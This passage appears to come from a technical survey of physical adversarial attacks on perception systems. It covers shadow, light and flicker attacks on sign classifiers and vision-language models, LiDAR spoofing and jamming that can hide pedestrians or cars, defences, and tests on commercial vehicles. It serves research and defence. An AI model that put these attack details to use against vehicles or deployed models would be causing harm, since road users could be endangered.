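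In the outdoor test, Zhong and colleagues cast a shadow on a 25 mph speed-limit sign and moved a camera towards it. The classifier misread all 220 frames and labelled 95.91% of them as a 35 mph sign. In a dark stairwell with an artificial light, the classifier misread between 95% and 100% of the frames in four videos of different signs.

The errors were stable across distance, but the researchers drew a box around the sign by hand in every frame before classifying it. As in the sticker experiments by Eykholt and colleagues, the attack was not tested with a detector that had to find the sign. The outdoor result also comes from one sign and one shadow, and the researchers did not compare that shadow with one in an arbitrary position.

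As a defence, the researchers retrained the classifiers on images with random shadows rather than shadows designed to cause errors. The share of attacks that failed rose from 1.73% to 40.93% for American signs and from 9.53% to 25.57% for German ones, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. This suggests that unfamiliarity with shadows explains part of the effect, though most attacks still succeeded after retraining.

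Sunlight also limits how long a shadow attack works. The sun moves about a quarter of a degree a minute, so the shadow of a card one metre from a sign shifts by roughly 4 millimetres a minute. Zhong and colleagues simulated this movement for eight German signs, with each shadow designed for 8:30 in the morning, and the attacks lasted from dozens of seconds to several minutes. The sun's width also blurs the edge of the card's shadow over about 9 millimetres, an effect left out of the sharp-edged triangles that Zhong and colleagues used.

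Later digital tests of shadow attacks by Irshad and colleagues had less favourable results. Across eight classifiers, the attacks' average success rates were 81.40% on one set of signs and 73.47% on another. The averages fell to between 18% and 38% when shadows designed on one classifier were tested on others. The simulated shadows also looked less natural than Zhong and colleagues suggest. People gave them 1.66 out of 5 for realism, the lowest score in the survey that also rated the imitation damage.

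### Coloured light against vision-language models

Some vision-language models, such as the widely used CLIP family, score how well an image matches each of a list of written labels. Others use a similar image encoder to write captions or answer questions. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to mislead both kinds with a coloured triangle of light. Nine numbers describe the triangle's position, size, shape and colour. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best candidates, searches for values that make the correct label unlikely.

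The digital test used 300 photographs and 80 possible labels. The table shows how often each model chose the correct one.

| Model | No attack | Simulated shadow | Coloured triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 97% | 84% | 29% |
| Meta-CLIP | 98% | 82% | 23% |
| EVA-CLIP | 98% | 95% | 36% |
| OpenAI CLIP | 93% | 79% | 11% |

Shadows harmed the performance of the CLIP models far less than that of the road-sign classifiers, perhaps because CLIP models are trained on much larger and more varied sets of photographs.

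The digital triangle is a half-transparent overlay, so it does not change colours the way real light does. If a white wall has pixel values of (240, 240, 240), a half-transparent blue triangle of (0, 0, 200) changes them to (120, 120, 220). This halves the red and green values, which real blue light would leave unchanged unless the camera adjusted its exposure. Adding light therefore cannot reproduce some of the simulated attacks. For the physical tests, Zhao and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring how their coloured light appeared on camera and starting the search from those colours.

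They then cast triangles on real objects and recorded videos of 5 to 7 seconds with a phone on a tripod. They measured the attack's success rate as the share of frames that the model misclassified. EVA-CLIP and OpenCLIP failed more often than OpenAI CLIP, whose attention maps hardly changed under attack. In the digital test, OpenAI CLIP had been the easiest model to fool and EVA-CLIP the hardest. The digital ranking therefore did not predict which models would resist real light, although the physical test may have included too few objects to rank them reliably.

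A six-second video at 30 frames per second contains 180 frames, but if the camera is fixed and the object is still, the frames are nearly identical. A high success rate across those frames therefore shows little more than that the attack survives camera noise.

Most of the evidence on captions and questions comes from digital tests. Zhao and colleagues tested images with triangles designed using each model's encoder. The share of correct answers fell from 68% to 24% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 63% to 6% for one version of BLIP-2. Captions were affected less, and GPT-4's ratings of their consistency fell by 16 to 28 points. In the physical tests, models mistook a backpack for a vase and a computer mouse for a remote control, but these are selected examples and the researchers report no success rate. All the models are also several years old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

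### Stripes from flickering light

Most digital cameras have a rolling shutter, which means that they expose the rows of an image one after another. If each row starts a time t_r after the previous one, row y starts at

t₀ + (y − 1) t_r

where t₀ is the moment the first row starts. In steady light this makes no difference to a still scene. If the light flickers, some rows collect more light than others, and the image contains horizontal stripes. People see only steady light if the flicker is fast enough.

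Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, used this effect to make a classifier mislabel ordinary objects. Their model of the image extends the additive model to light that changes over time:

I = I_amb + I_sig · g(y + δ)

I_amb is the image in ambient light alone, and I_sig is what the attacker's light adds at full strength. The function g(y), which ranges from 0 to 1, is the average brightness of the flickering light while row y is exposed. The offset δ depends on when the camera happens to start capturing the image.

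Exposure time determines how sharp the stripes are. Suppose the light's brightness rises and falls as a sine wave with period τ, and each row collects light for a time t_e. Averaging over the exposure multiplies the contrast of the stripes by

|sin(π t_e / τ)| / (π t_e / τ)

An exposure lasting a tenth of the flicker period keeps 98% of the stripes' contrast, and one lasting half the period keeps 64%. When the exposure lasts exactly one period, every row collects the same amount of light and the stripes disappear. As the exposure gets longer, more complicated flicker patterns lose their fine detail first.

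The offset determines where the stripes fall. If each row starts 10 microseconds after the last, a camera that starts half a millisecond later records the stripes shifted by 50 rows. The attacker cannot control the shutter, so a stripe that crosses the middle of a mug in one image may cross its base in the next. Sayles and colleagues therefore applied expectation over transformation to timing, optimising the flicker for its average effect over many offsets as well as over changes in viewpoint, lighting and colour. The attacker has few patterns to choose from, because the stripes must be horizontal and translucent and must work at any height in the image.

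With full access to a classifier, Sayles and colleagues made it give their chosen label in up to 84% of physical tests. The highest rate was for a coffee mug, which may have been an easy object to attack, since in the published example the classifier recognised it with only 55% confidence in normal light. The attack worked best at exposures shorter than 1/750 of a second.

The need for a short exposure conflicts with the need for dim surroundings. In a dark room, the attacker's light provides most of the illumination, but a camera on automatic settings usually uses a long exposure, which blurs the stripes. In sunlight, the exposure is short enough, but the ambient light overwhelms the flicker. Cameras with a global shutter expose every row at the same time, so flickering light can change the brightness and colour of the whole image but cannot produce stripes.

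## Experiments on LiDAR and other active sensors

Unlike a camera, which records the light that reaches it, an active sensor sends out its own signal and measures what comes back, so an attacker can deceive it with a false return. The best-studied example is LiDAR, which turns the reflections of its laser pulses into a point cloud, a set of 3D points that a detector uses to find cars and people. A hiding attack makes a real object go undetected, and an appearing attack makes the system detect an object that isn't there.

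### From return time to distance

If a pulse leaves at time τ₀ and its echo arrives at τ₁, the distance to the surface is

R = c (τ₁ − τ₀) / 2

where c is the speed of light, and the division by two accounts for the journey out and back. Light travels about 0.3 metres in a nanosecond, so an echo that arrives after 400 nanoseconds comes from 0.3 × 400 / 2 = 60 metres away.

A LiDAR sensor can register an attacker's pulse as an echo, but the attacker must time the pulse precisely, because an error of one nanosecond moves the false point by 15 centimetres.

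The timing of an attacker's pulse changes only the distance at which a false point appears. The LiDAR takes the direction of each point from where it aimed its own laser, so a false point always lies somewhere along that line. To draw a false car, an attacker has to place hundreds of points at the right distances in slightly different directions, which requires knowing when the sensor will fire and where it will be pointing.

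### Objects that a LiDAR misreads

An attacker who builds an object avoids the timing problem, because the sensor's own pulses bounce off it. The attacker mainly adjusts the object's shape, much as one adjusts the colours of a printed patch. In 2020, Tu and colleagues designed shapes that sit on a car's roof and hide the car from a LiDAR detector. In 2021, Cao and colleagues designed objects meant to be invisible to both a camera and a LiDAR, to attack driving systems that combine the two. Such an object is harder to design because any change to its surface alters both the LiDAR echoes and the shading in the camera image, and may help against one sensor but hurt against the other.

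Objects can also cause appearing attacks. *Exorcising ''Wraith''* (2023) describes a specially shaped object by Yang and colleagues that a detector classifies as a car, with a bounding box much larger than the object.

*LiDAttack* (2024) tested its attack by placing printed objects next to a target and scanning the scene with a real LiDAR. Indoors, the objects designed for the attack misled the detectors, while ordinary objects did not. Outdoors, with an object beside a bicycle, the attack succeeded less often at closer range. The paper attributes this to nearby targets returning more points, which makes them easier to recognise. If the angle between pulses is constant, halving the distance roughly quadruples the number of points on the target. By contrast, a sticker designed to fool a camera usually becomes less effective with distance.

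The ordinary objects are a fair control only if they were in exactly the same places as the designed ones. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which the location of the added points mattered more than the object's shape, so almost any object in the right place could hide a target.

*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) considers how mirrors mislead LiDAR. If a pulse hits a mirror 10 metres away and then a wall 15 metres beyond it, the LiDAR records a point 25 metres away in the direction of the mirror. The timing is correct, but the LiDAR calculates the point's position as if the light had travelled in a straight line.

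### False echoes before 2023

*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) traces false-echo attacks to 2015, when researchers recorded a LiDAR's pulses and sent them back. Because a relayed pulse arrives late, this method cannot place a false object closer than the attacker's equipment. Later attackers synchronised their pulses with the sensor's scan, which let them predict its next shots and make a false object appear closer.

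A detector does not necessarily register a cluster of false points as an object. The experiments in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) used Apollo, Baidu's open driving system. False points added without regard to the detector produced no obstacle, so the researchers optimised the pattern against Apollo's detector. According to *Exorcising ''Wraith''*, later work found that the optimised pattern did not transfer to two other detectors, PointPillars and PointRCNN.

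By 2020, attackers could inject about 200 points into a LiDAR scan, and researchers generally assumed that the points could be arranged in any pattern. They had tested this assumption almost exclusively on one older sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16.

### Nine commercial LiDARs

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues compared nine LiDARs, three first-generation and six newer models. With better equipment, they injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16's point cloud, enough to form the shape of a whole car without exploiting any weakness in the detector. Individual points were off by about 10 centimetres, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 centimetres between scans. These correspond to timing errors of roughly 0.7 and 2.3 nanoseconds.

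Of the seven sensors tested for injection, the VLP-16 was the only one on which an attacker could create a chosen pattern of false points. Another first-generation model, the VLP-32c, fires two lasers at once, so false points appeared in pairs at the same distance. The newer sensors each used one of two methods to prevent synchronisation.

Some LiDARs randomise the time between shots. The attacker can't predict the next shot, so false points scatter along the beam, by several metres or tens of metres on most of these sensors. The Hesai XT32 instead uses pulse fingerprinting. It appears to send each measurement as a pair of pulses with a varying gap, and it accepts an echo only if the gap matches. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other, and the protection against attackers is a side effect.

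Sato and colleagues simulated attacks that add false cars to LiDAR data, using five detectors trained on the same driving dataset. The attacks succeeded in 80 to 100% of cases without randomised timing, and in 16 to 34% when averaged over the timing patterns of five newer sensors. The simulated scatter seems to be twice as large as it should be, because the paper's formula correctly halves the travel time but the scatter values it lists match the full travel time. For the Robosense Helios, which has the weakest randomisation, the paper's timing measurements imply a scatter of about 0.75 metres, but the simulation used 1.5 metres. The simulation may therefore overstate the benefit of weak randomisation, though scatter of tens of metres would destroy a car's shape even if halved.

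The training data also affected the result. A PointPillars detector trained on the nuScenes dataset always accepted the false car, however strong the randomisation, probably because it could recognise a car from as few as 10 points. The same sensitivity made it harder to attack by removing points.

### Hiding objects without synchronisation

An attacker can hide an object without sending a precise pattern of pulses. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues sent a rapid stream of pulses, so that a false pulse was likely to arrive during each measurement. The real points jumped to random distances, and the object lost its shape. The attack worked on newer sensors because it did not depend on predicting their next shot.

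The table shows the share of points the attack removed within the affected angle. The last column comes from a driving simulator, in which Apollo approached a stationary car at 40 km/h and the attack began 18 metres away.

| LiDAR | Protective feature | Points removed | Simulated collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 78.1% | 10 of 10 |
| VLP-32c | Two lasers at once | 72.2% | 10 of 10 |
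| Livox Horizon | Randomised timing | 79.9% | Not tested |
| Intel L515 | Randomised timing | 91.3% | Not tested |
| Robosense Helios | Randomised timing | 24.8% | 10 of 10 |
| Hesai XT32 | Fingerprinting | 2.1% | 0 of 10 |

The figure for the Helios is misleading because this sensor scans an unusually tall area. In the central part of that area, where cars and people appear, the attack removed about as many points as it did on the other sensors without fingerprinting. The researchers removed only 28 points from a seventh sensor, the Ouster OS1-32, but they had no laser at its wavelength, so this result is weak evidence about its defences.

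With the XT32, the attack hid the car in up to 32% of cases when the researchers tested the detector alone, but it never caused a collision in the full system. The researchers suggest that the remaining detections were enough for Apollo's tracker. Fingerprinting was much less useful against an appearing attack because random pulses still matched the gap often enough to create about 100 points. Limiting a false car to 100 points lowered the attack's success rate by only 3% on average.

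A fingerprint with more pulses would be harder to match by chance, but eye safety limits the total laser power. Dividing the same power among N pulses reduces the sensor's range by a factor of roughly √N, so using four pulses instead of one cuts the range by about half.

In a physical test, the removal attack hid five real vehicles from Apollo's detector for more than 10 seconds, but the LiDAR was stationary and the collisions happened only in simulation.

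### Aiming at a moving sensor

On a road, the attacker also has to keep the beam on a small, moving sensor. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues calculate in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025) that an aiming error of one degree makes the beam miss by 1.7 metres at a distance of 100 metres. At close range, aiming is difficult because the car's direction from the equipment changes quickly. If a car travels at 60 km/h along a line 3 metres to the side of the equipment, this direction changes by about a quarter of a degree per second at 110 metres and by about 12 degrees per second at 15 metres.

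Earlier experiments had reached speeds of at most 5 km/h and distances of at most 15 metres. In a stationary indoor test, an earlier method that used an ordinary camera to find the sensor worked at 5 metres but never at 10. The new system found three different LiDARs in at least 90% of attempts at distances up to 20 metres. It also tracked a LiDAR on a hand-pushed cart in 95% of frames.

Sato and colleagues ran their road tests on a rented private road, with a LiDAR mounted on a human-driven car. A pedestrian stood 2 metres outside the lane, and the attack equipment stood at the roadside 10 metres from the pedestrian. The car made four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h. The attack began when the car was up to 110 metres from the equipment, and the researchers measured its effect over the last 70 metres before the pedestrian.

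The experiments used two newer sensors, the Horizon, which has randomised timing, and the Hesai AT128, which has fingerprinting. A stronger attack, developed for the AT128, requires the attacker to know roughly when the sensor scans the target. In stationary tests on two fingerprinted sensors, it removed 96 to 100% of the points in a limited area, while the older attack removed about 20% at most.

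The table gives the attack success rates at 60 km/h and how often the detector missed the pedestrian without any attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, missed anyway | Horizon, attack success | AT128, missed anyway | AT128, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
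| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

In the Horizon tests, the detector always found the pedestrian between 20 and 30 metres away without an attack and almost never did with one. The attack succeeded 96% to 100% of the time in that range at all six speeds, so driving faster did not protect the car. Sato and colleagues give a braking distance of 20 metres at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time, so a system that first detected the pedestrian closer than that would be too late to stop.

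The AT128 results are clear only at longer distances. Between 20 and 30 metres, the attack succeeded 50% of the time, but the detector missed the pedestrian 51% of the time without an attack. Below 10 metres, the attack's success rate was lower than the ordinary miss rate. The researchers attribute the decline to scans in which their equipment failed to register the LiDAR's pulses and therefore did not fire. Because the detector normally missed the pedestrian so often, it is impossible to say how well the attack worked at those distances.

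The samples are also small. At 60 km/h a car covers 10 metres in 0.6 seconds, so a sensor that scans ten times a second makes about six scans per 10-metre distance band in each run, or 24 over four runs. The scans within one run resemble each other.

In another test at 60 km/h, the researchers injected a false wall into the VLP-32c's point cloud. The wall averaged about 1,000 points at 20 to 30 metres and about 250 at 50 to 60 metres. A wall is probably easy to inject on this sensor because paired points at equal distances do not distort a flat surface.

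### Two closed-loop tests at low speed

A person drove the car in all the 60 km/h runs, so a missed pedestrian could not change what the car did. Sato and colleagues ran two closed-loop tests, in which the driving software controlled the vehicle based on the sensor's data. They used a small autonomous vehicle with a VLP-32c LiDAR and Autoware, an open-source driving system.

In the hiding attack, at up to 5 km/h, the vehicle drove into an inflatable car, whereas it stopped 7 metres before the car when there was no attack. In the appearing attack, at up to 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there while the attack continued. The researchers give no success rate for either test.

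Low speed makes aiming easier but a collision harder to cause. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a vehicle that needs 20 metres to stop from 60 km/h needs only about 14 centimetres from 5 km/h. The attack had to keep the inflatable car hidden almost until contact, whereas at 60 km/h it could stop working about 20 metres before contact. The test is good evidence that missing points can cause a collision, but it does not measure how often this would happen on a road.

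The closed-loop tests also used a first-generation sensor and a detector that relied on LiDAR alone. No experiment combined a newer sensor, high speed and automated driving. Sato and colleagues argue that current autonomous vehicles depend heavily on LiDAR, but they did not test whether a vehicle that also used cameras and radar would have stopped.

The basic hiding attack needed a laser of the right wavelength but no knowledge of the scan pattern. The version for fingerprinted sensors required knowing the approximate scan timing, and the false wall needed a fully predictable sensor. All the driving tests assumed a straight, flat road and a known sensor height, because the equipment could follow a target only from side to side.

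Sato and colleagues estimate that the device costs $2,300 and the laboratory instruments about $10,000, and they say that building the device takes considerable engineering effort. They informed five LiDAR suppliers and eight driving companies. Their work suggests that a skilled team with time to prepare a site could carry out a roadside attack, although commercial vehicles may have protections that the researchers could not test.

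### Interference with the electronics

*PhantomLiDAR* attacks LiDAR with radio-frequency signals instead of light. Wires inside a LiDAR can act as antennas, so interference can enter the circuits without passing through the lens. The interference can disturb the distance measurement directly, or affect an internal monitoring sensor and make the LiDAR react to a fault that does not exist.

Jin and colleagues tested five commercial LiDARs at close range. They removed points from all five, including four with randomised timing. Two sensors lost the whole point cloud and the other three lost part of it. Two also shut down and had to be restarted, but only when the antenna was within half a metre. The researchers could inject a chosen pattern, such as the outline of a pedestrian, on two sensors.

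Aiming the antenna matters much less than aiming a laser. From 1 metre away, the antenna could point 35 degrees to the side and still hide a car. Distance is the main obstacle, because the interference weakens quickly. The farthest successful attack was from 5.5 metres, and beyond 1.5 metres success depended on the antenna's position.

In the moving tests, a vehicle carrying a VLP-16 LiDAR travelled at less than 10 km/h while the attackers tried to hide their own car from the detector. They succeeded in 436 of 500 frames when following the vehicle and in 167 of 200 when parked at the roadside within 4 metres. Each total comes from only five runs. The researchers measured the detector's output and did not test a commercial autonomous vehicle.

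Interference can also cause small distance errors, which seem less serious. When Jin and colleagues added random errors of up to 10 centimetres to stored driving data, five detectors kept more than 92% of their usual average precision. Detectors that combined LiDAR with a camera generally lost less accuracy, although one that merged the two sensors' results only at the end benefited less.

Other electronic sensors are also vulnerable to electromagnetic interference. Jin and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers used electromagnetic signals to put false speech into microphones without making any sound. For LiDAR, they recommend shielding, filters and stricter testing standards. Fingerprinting the LiDAR's light would not stop interference that triggers a false fault.

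### Checking whether an echo is genuine

Against lasers, Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, propose a fingerprint with two parts. Their LiDAR sends pairs of pulses and varies both the gap Δt between them and the ratio r of their strengths. It accepts a returning pair only if

|Δt′ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r′ − r| ≤ ε

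where Δt′ and r′ are the measured values and τ and ε are the allowed errors. The ratio survives reflection because both pulses follow the same path. If the pulses start with strengths of 5 and 3 and 1% of the light returns, they arrive as 0.05 and 0.03, still in the ratio 5 to 3. If random pulses matched the gap one time in ten and the ratio one time in ten, independently, they would match both only one time in a hundred.

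In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, the removal attack destroyed every measurement without this defence, but 73% survived with it. The researchers imitated the two strengths by scanning the scene twice and applied the check to the recordings afterwards, so they have not yet shown that the sensor can do this in real time. They note that stopping an attacker who relays the sensor's own pulses would require a different defence.

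Software can look for objects that behave implausibly. The method in *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) flagged more than 98% of false vehicles that appeared in a single frame, but a much smaller share of false pedestrians and cyclists. A false wall that stayed in place for many scans would be a harder test.

Detecting a removal attack should be easier than recovering the hidden object, because the attack leaves a distinctive cloud of random points. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) notes that the false points are statistically similar to real ones, so its method uses the full received signal instead of the finished point cloud.

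Sato and colleagues suggest that a vehicle could slow down when it detects such an attack. This would reduce the risk of a serious collision, but it would let an attacker with a removal device hold up traffic, much as the false wall did.

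## Commercial vehicles and reports from outside the laboratory

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers chose the model they attacked and could inspect its output. Commercial cars use closed systems, in which a camera feeds an unknown detector and other software decides when to show a sign on the dashboard. Two earlier teams tried printed sign attacks on commercial cars, but each tested only one vehicle model.

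### Six patterns and four cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four vehicle models from 2023 and 2024. They tried only hiding attacks, with patches on real signs. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the patches on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the patches also working against the cars' systems.

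The researchers chose the three published attacks that had already hidden printed signs from unfamiliar models: RP2, a version of the stickers by Eykholt and colleagues adapted to fool detectors; SIB, from 2019; and FTE, from 2022. No code was available, so they rebuilt all three. Under the original test conditions, the rebuilt RP2 succeeded in 60.5% of cases (63.5% in the original paper), SIB in 84.5% (60.5%) and FTE in 98.7% (98.8%). Poor copying is therefore unlikely to explain a failure on the cars.

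The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Each drive began about 50 metres from the sign, at the site's speed limit of 5 mph. Two of the cars could recognise STOP signs and three could recognise speed-limit signs, which gave five functions to attack. Three attacks and two surrogates brought the total to 30 combinations, and the researchers tested each one in three drives. An attack succeeded if the display did not show a STOP sign before the car passed it, or a speed-limit sign as the car passed it.

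| Car | Sign | Drives in which the car displayed the ordinary sign | Patterns that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | STOP | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | STOP | 3 of 3 | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | 25 mph limit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | 25 mph limit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | 25 mph limit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 |

Two patterns, RP2 designed on Faster R-CNN and SIB designed on YOLOv5, hid the STOP sign from car C2 on every drive. The other 28 combinations never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the three original papers. FTE failed on all four cars, although its designers had reported success against an unnamed commercial vehicle.

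The gap between 6.67% and 51.6% is partly due to different units. The original papers reported results per frame on academic models, while Wang and colleagues reported them per complete drive.

Three drives are also too few to estimate the success rate of any single combination precisely. With 95% bounds, a pattern that failed all three times could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, and one that worked all three times could have a rate as low as 37%. The researchers argue that identical results leave no variance to analyse and that a few more drives would probably change nothing, but these bounds can be calculated without any variance. The pooled evidence is much stronger, because 84 drives without a success would be very unlikely if such attacks often worked on these functions.

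Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They tested four car models but, to protect the manufacturers, they name five (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without saying which one they didn't test. The 33.2% estimate is too high because it is the market share of all five brands, including the untested one, and it assumes that one model represents everything its brand sells. The anonymity also makes the study hard to repeat, and a software update could change the results.

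### Signs that stay in memory

To find out why so many attacks failed, the researchers tested what happens when a sign disappears. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and hid the sign. After waiting 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where the sign had been.

Cars C2, C3 and C4 responded in every run as if the sign were still there. The STOP sign stayed on C2's display until the car had passed the sign's location, and speed limits appeared on the displays as the cars passed that point. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation, in which the system stores a sign's type and position and deletes them only after the car has passed, however long that takes. An ordinary tracker typically drops a missing object within three seconds. Car C1 showed no such memory, even after the shortest wait.

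This design is sensible because a driver still has to obey a sign that a lorry has just blocked from view. It also makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier, since the car needs to detect a sign only briefly at any point in the approach.

However, spatial memory does not explain which cars resisted the attacks. C1 had none and resisted all six patterns, while C2's STOP-sign function had it and was the only one that failed. A car at 5 mph takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, so the two successful patterns must have prevented C2 from storing the sign throughout that time, on three drives. The cars' detectors therefore probably differ greatly. The researchers suggest that a manufacturer might make a detector more cautious to avoid false alarms, but they could not inspect the software to check.

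### Success at every moment or at any moment

Suppose a car moving at speed v can detect a sign over a distance d and needs a time t to store it. The approach then contains m = d/(vt) moments at which the system could store the sign. If the attack succeeds with probability f₁ at the first moment, f₂ at the next and so on, and the outcomes are independent, the chances of success for the whole approach are

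hiding: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing: 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

Researchers usually measure success over a few distance ranges, not at every moment. Wang and colleagues therefore divide d into n equal ranges and treat the rate fᵢ in each range as the rate for every moment within it:

SysHA = ∏ fᵢ^(d/(nvt))

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(nvt))

SysHA is the system-level success rate of a hiding attack, and SysAA is that of an appearing attack.

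At 25 mph, a car covers 45 metres in about four seconds. If it needs 0.2 seconds to store a sign, it has 20 opportunities to do so during the approach. A hiding attack must succeed every time, so one with a 90% success rate per opportunity has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach. An appearing attack with the same rate is almost certain to work because it needs to succeed only once. Even with a rate of 10% per opportunity, it would succeed in 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, of approaches.

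As in the earlier stop-sign example, these results depend heavily on the assumption that frames are independent, and real frames are not. In the table, the rate stays at 90% per moment, and only the relationship between outcomes changes.

| Relation between the 20 moments | Hiding attack | Appearing attack |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 12% | Almost 100% |
| Four independent groups of five, with one shared outcome per group | 66% | 99.99% |
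| One shared outcome for the whole approach | 90% | 90% |

This kind of correlation makes hiding easier and appearing slightly harder, so the published formulas probably exaggerate the difference between the two. Hiding becomes harder, however, if the attack works poorly over some range of distances. If the 90% success rate comes from an attack that always succeeds at 18 moments and always fails at two, the hiding attack never works.

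The number of moments also depends on speed. There are five times as many at 5 mph as at 25 mph, so the rooftop tests may have been harder for hiding attacks than an ordinary road would be.

The storage time t is also uncertain. The shortest display in the memory test lasted one second, so the test shows only that t is at most one second for three of the cars. The researchers average over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and over three speeds. They also treat the share of frames in which an attack works as the chance that it works for a whole storage period. This makes SysHA too low if a system needs several detections in a row to store a sign, because isolated detections then do not defeat the attack, and too high if one detection is enough.

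### Earlier attacks scored again

The researchers then printed the earlier STOP-sign attacks, measured them outdoors at up to 30 metres, and recalculated their success. The transfer figures are averages across six detectors that were not used to design the attacks.

| Hiding attack | Access to the model | Average success by frame | SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | White-box | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | White-box | 87.1% | 45.1% |
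| FTE | White-box | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| RP2 | Transfer | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | Transfer | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | Transfer | 35.7% | 11.0% |

An attack can fail because it works poorly at one range of distances. FTE hid the sign in 88.9% of frames within 5 metres but in 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres. A car at 30 mph spends about 0.4 seconds in the farther range, which may be long enough for its system to detect and store the sign.

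RP2 and FTE have higher system-level success rates on unfamiliar models than on the models they were designed for, which seems backwards. A likely reason is that the transfer rates are averages over six detectors. A single detector that misses the sign throughout the approach can raise the average considerably, even if the others rarely fail.

The new metric, which accounts for memorisation, reverses the ranking of SIB's hiding and appearing attacks. Measured by frame, the white-box appearing attack was only about a third as successful as the hiding attack. With memorisation, the appearing attack has a success rate of 87.6%, compared with 45.1% for the hiding attack. On unfamiliar models, the figures are 64.2% and 12.4%.

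It also makes some improvements less valuable. One SIB technique places a small pattern for short distances inside a larger one for long distances. Adding it to RP2's appearing attack raised per-frame success by 22 percentage points but SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

The average SysHA on unfamiliar models is 12.6%, fairly close to the 6.67% measured on real cars. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign that memorisation may be a major reason for the low success on cars. The similarity is weak evidence for this, because the cars' detectors are unknown and C1 resisted every attack without memorising anything.

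### From a missed sign to a missed stop

A dashboard display only informs the driver. In an automated car, a missed sign matters only if the tracker, planner and controls also fail to stop the car. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested this by combining measurements of printed signs with a simulated car.

They filmed full-size printed STOP signs from 45 to 4 metres away and recorded how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. In the simulator, they removed detections at random to match those rates. The simulated car had a tracker, a planner from Apollo, and standard steering and speed controllers.

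The team tested five pairings of an attack with a detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. The car never ran the STOP sign, although the attacks succeeded in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames on average. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, just before the car had to brake, the YOLOv3 detector still found the sign altered by SIB in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker would not drop it.

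The 71.2% for RP2 comes mostly from the detector's short range. YOLOv2 found the ordinary sign in only 31.3% of frames between 15 and 20 metres and never found it beyond 20 metres. Averaged over the nine ranges in the same way, it missed the ordinary sign 66.4% of the time, so the stickers added less than five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

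The same problem affects the rescored attacks. RP2's white-box rates in the later study by Wang, Xie and colleagues match these measurements at each range. RP2's per-frame success rate of 56.8% should therefore be compared with about 49.6% for a sign without stickers.

Removing detections at random also makes the simulated attacks weaker than they might be in reality, because it rarely produces the long run of misses that makes a tracker drop an object. If a detector has a 60% chance of missing each frame, independently of the others, the chance that it misses six particular frames in a row is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. For 40 frames, it is about one in a billion. Real misses tend to cluster, which would make the tracker more likely to drop the sign.

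Wang, Luo and colleagues then made two changes to the attacks. They first corrected the distribution of sign sizes used in optimisation. A sign of width L at distance D appears s = fL/D pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. For a car approaching at constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign is s pixels wide is proportional to 1/s², so a width near 30 pixels is about 11 times as common as a width near 100 pixels. Earlier designers had sampled sizes evenly in their expectation over transformation, which gave too much weight to close views.

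They also restricted the optimisation to distances at which hiding the sign affects the outcome. This excludes distances too short for the car to brake in time and those beyond the detector's normal range, where it would not detect the sign anyway.

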